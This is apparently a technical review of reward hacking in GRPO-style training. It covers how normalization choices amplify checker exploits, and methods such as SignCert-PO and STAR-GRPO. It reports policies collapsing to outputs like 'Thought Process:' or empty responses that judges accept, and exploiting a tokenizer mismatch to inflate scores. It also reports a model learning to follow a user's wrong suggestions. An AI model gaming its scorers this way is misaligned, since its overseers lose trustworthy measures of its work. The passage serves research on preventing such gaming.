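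Language models that act as checkers have natural triggers, which are outputs they tend to accept even when the answer is wrong. In one experiment that *Checking the Checkers* cites, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. In another, five of ten runs on math problems collapsed, mostly to empty responses. False positives don't always lead to collapse. In a further study, training on incomplete unit tests raised the measured reward by 8.4 points, with almost no effect on held-out accuracy.

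The results of testing the checker before training can also become outdated. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one checker, which judged answers without a reference solution, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### Rare successes on hard prompts

Exploits are a bigger concern on hard prompts. Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of responses to every prompt and always passes. Exploits then make up 2% of accepted answers on a prompt that the policy solves half the time without the exploit, but 91% on one that it solves 0.1% of the time. Standardization's weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) puts more emphasis on such hard prompts, where a pass is most likely to be false.

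The shift matters if the exploit is a general behavior that one parameter can strengthen on all prompts at once. If e is the exploit's share of responses, raising that parameter increases the pass rate p in proportion to e(1 − p). Multiplying this by each rule's weight gives the push toward the exploit, which the table shows relative to the push from the easiest of the three prompts.

| Honest success rate | Exploits among accepted answers | Mean-centering | Standardization, large groups | Standardization, groups of 8 |
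|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 17% | 1.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 2.0 | 9.7 | 2.8 |

The added risk is moderate at common group sizes, but sampling more responses for hard prompts, which normally improves the estimate, increases the risk. Standardization also makes the exploit spread faster, especially in larger groups. If only the exploit passes on a prompt, we can substitute it for the right answer in Rad and colleagues' formula to calculate how long it takes to grow from 0.1% to 50% of responses. At the same learning rate, this takes about a sixteenth as long with standardization as with mean-centering in large groups, and about a third as long in groups of eight. A rare correct solution would spread faster by the same factors, so whether standardization helps depends on whether correct solutions or exploits are more common among the accepted answers.

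Checkers may also reject a larger share of correct answers on hard problems. In *Checking the Checkers*, one checker rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Such rejections make accepted correct answers even rarer on hard problems.

Hou's experiments don't isolate this risk, because the runs with degraded checkers all used the standard normalization. The experiments compared four variants of the normalization only with a correct checker. Those variants ended with average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%, and two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Isolating the risk would require training with and without the division on both easy and hard prompts, using a checker with a known exploit.

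### Discounting advantages with a fragile sign

A reward model has no single false-positive rate, but its errors can still make the policy more likely to produce a bad response. SignCert-PO, the method proposed in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model.

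A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, the feature vector h, and computes the score as w·h + b, where w and b are learned. Subtracting the group mean removes b:

Aⱼ = w·(hⱼ − h̄)

where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. If w changes by a vector of length ε, the advantage changes by at most ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse the sign therefore has length

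Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

SignCert-PO replaces each response's advantage Aⱼ with its worst case under changes of length ε, which is (1 − ε/Δⱼ)Aⱼ. It sets ε so that a chosen share of the batch, between 10% and 50%, has Δⱼ below ε. Those responses get a negative weight, so the update pushes them in the opposite direction.

The exact formula for the worst case requires mean-centering alone, which makes the advantage linear in w. Under standardization, changing w also changes the scores of all the other responses, and therefore the divisor. A positive divisor can't change a sign, so the distance Δⱼ stays the same, but the worst-case advantage no longer has this simple form. Ono and colleagues suggest an approximation for GRPO.

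The reward models used to test the method were trained on the preferences of a stronger model, which also judged the results. The table shows how often the judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response. The baselines are Dr. GRPO, which here only mean-centers the rewards, and AdvPO, which lowers rewards where the reward model seems uncertain.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
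|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The gain is largest where training with Dr. GRPO led to reward hacking. With Pythia 1B, Dr. GRPO reached 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, so stopping training at the right moment would have achieved most of the improvement. Ono and colleagues also used the judge's win rate to choose every method's settings, which isn't possible when the true quality is unknown. SignCert-PO also collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak.

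SignCert-PO mostly discounts responses with small advantages. Their distance from the group's average features varied much less than the size of their advantages, and a simpler version that used only advantage size still beat Dr. GRPO and AdvPO on Pythia 1B. SignCert-PO therefore treats near-ties almost the opposite way standardization does.

It does little about large errors. Suppose a batch consists of the two earlier groups of eight, one with an exploit that scores 5.0 and the other with near-ties. If all responses are equally far from their group's average features and ε is set at the 40th percentile, the exploit's advantage falls only from 3.24 to 3.20. It would fall further if the exploit had unusual features. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that one large error can also shift the group mean enough to give the other responses' advantages the wrong sign.

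### Estimating reliability before normalizing

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the effect one bad score has on the rest of the group. The method scores every response twice, once with the training reward and once with a second scorer or a second way of presenting the response. When the training score is much higher than the second score, the response gets a reliability w below 1.

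The order of operations matters. Suppose seven responses score 0 and an eighth has a high score with a reliability of 0.01. The table compares three ways of using the reliability value with ordinary standardization.

| Method | Advantage of the unreliable response | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|
| Standardize | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Standardize, then multiply by w | +0.026 | −0.38 |
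| Standardize with a weighted mean and standard deviation, then multiply by w | +0.26 | −0.038 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most +0.01 | between −0.0014 and 0 |

Multiplying by w after normalization suppresses the suspicious response's advantage but leaves the other seven with a penalty caused only by its score. Weighting the mean and standard deviation reduces this penalty. But the weighted standard deviation also shrinks when w is small, and dividing by it restores part of the advantage that weighting removed. STAR-GRPO fits a weighted center for each group and one scale for the whole batch. It then limits the size of each advantage and multiplies it by the reliability of both the response and the group. The group factor is needed because relative weights alone don't indicate when every response in a group is suspect.

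In the main test, Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with groups of 16 answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against a written rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a second score without the rubric. On a scale from 0 to 1, a training score 0.3 above the second score had a reliability of about 0.07. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used only as an independent judge, gave STAR-GRPO an average score of 0.317 and GRPO 0.271, although STAR-GRPO had the lower training score (0.549 against 0.564). This is good evidence that the second score helped, but GRPO had no access to it. Training GRPO on the average of the two scores would show how much the new normalization adds. Each method was also run only once.

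Another experiment casts doubt on whether the full method is needed. The code passed the policy's token numbers directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary, so the reward model scored a different text from the one the policy wrote. GRPO exploited this mismatch, raising the faulty score from −1.9 to 9.6 while its responses grew to the length limit. STAR-GRPO optimized the score of the properly decoded text and raised it by 1.8 points. But plain GRPO trained on the decoded text raised the same score by 3.2 points, with shorter responses. The two runs averaged the loss differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but replacing the faulty score seems to have been enough.

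Tian and colleagues also prove that comparing two judges' scores can't detect an error that raises both equally. If both judges overrate long answers, the method treats the inflated scores as reliable.

### How unrewarded traits spread

A policy can also acquire habits that no scorer rewards. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe this using the Price equation (1970), a formula for how natural selection changes the average value of a trait.

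Let z(y) measure some trait of a response y, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. Let ω(y) be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait after the update is E[ωz], where E averages over the old policy's responses. Since E[ω] = 1, the change is

E[ωz] − E[z] = Cov(ω, z)

The trait becomes more common if responses with it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason. If each response's probability grows by a percentage proportional to its advantage, ω is about 1 + αA for a small α, and the trait's frequency changes by about α Cov(A, z). This is only an approximation for a neural network, where raising one response's probability also affects the probabilities of others.

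Normalization changes the advantage A. On a single prompt with large groups, mean-centering spreads a trait in proportion to Cov(r, z), the covariance between reward and trait. Standardization divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, which leaves the correlation between reward and trait times the trait's standard deviation. The spread then depends on how consistently the trait accompanies higher scores, not on how much reward goes with it.

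Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. One of three runs did so at 50%, and none did at 25%, which is no better than guessing, or at 10%. The summed covariances from each update matched the average change in this behavior to within 0.016.

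The marks in this experiment were correct, so better checking would not have prevented the habit. Following suggestions was correlated with being right during training, and centering or rescaling the rewards can't remove such a correlation. Engineers can use the Price equation to monitor a trait they are worried about, but it doesn't predict which traits will spread over a long training run, because the covariance changes as the policy does.

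### Errors that do no harm

Some wrong scores have little effect, and a few even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves this for policies that follow the exact gradient of the expected reward on a single prompt. If a bad response scores below the policy's average, its advantage is negative however wrong the score is, so the error rarely matters. Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces also have little effect, at least for a limited time.

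Underrating a mediocre response can speed up training. In one simulation, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre but more common one 0.8, and all others −1. With these correct rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled there. When the reward for the mediocre response was wrongly set to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

Partial credit can have the same drawback. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO on prompts with two formatting constraints, one much easier than the other at the start. With half a point for each constraint, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, but it learned both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both. When the constraints were about equally easy, either reward worked well.

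The theory leaves out the standard deviation, and dividing by it can make an otherwise harmless error harmful. Suppose seven responses score from 1.0 to 1.6 and an eighth should score 1.3 but gets −5. Under mean-centering, the advantages of the best and worst of the seven still differ by 0.6. Under standardization, the error cuts the difference from 3.2 to 0.29, so the policy learns much less from the group even though seven of its eight scores are right.
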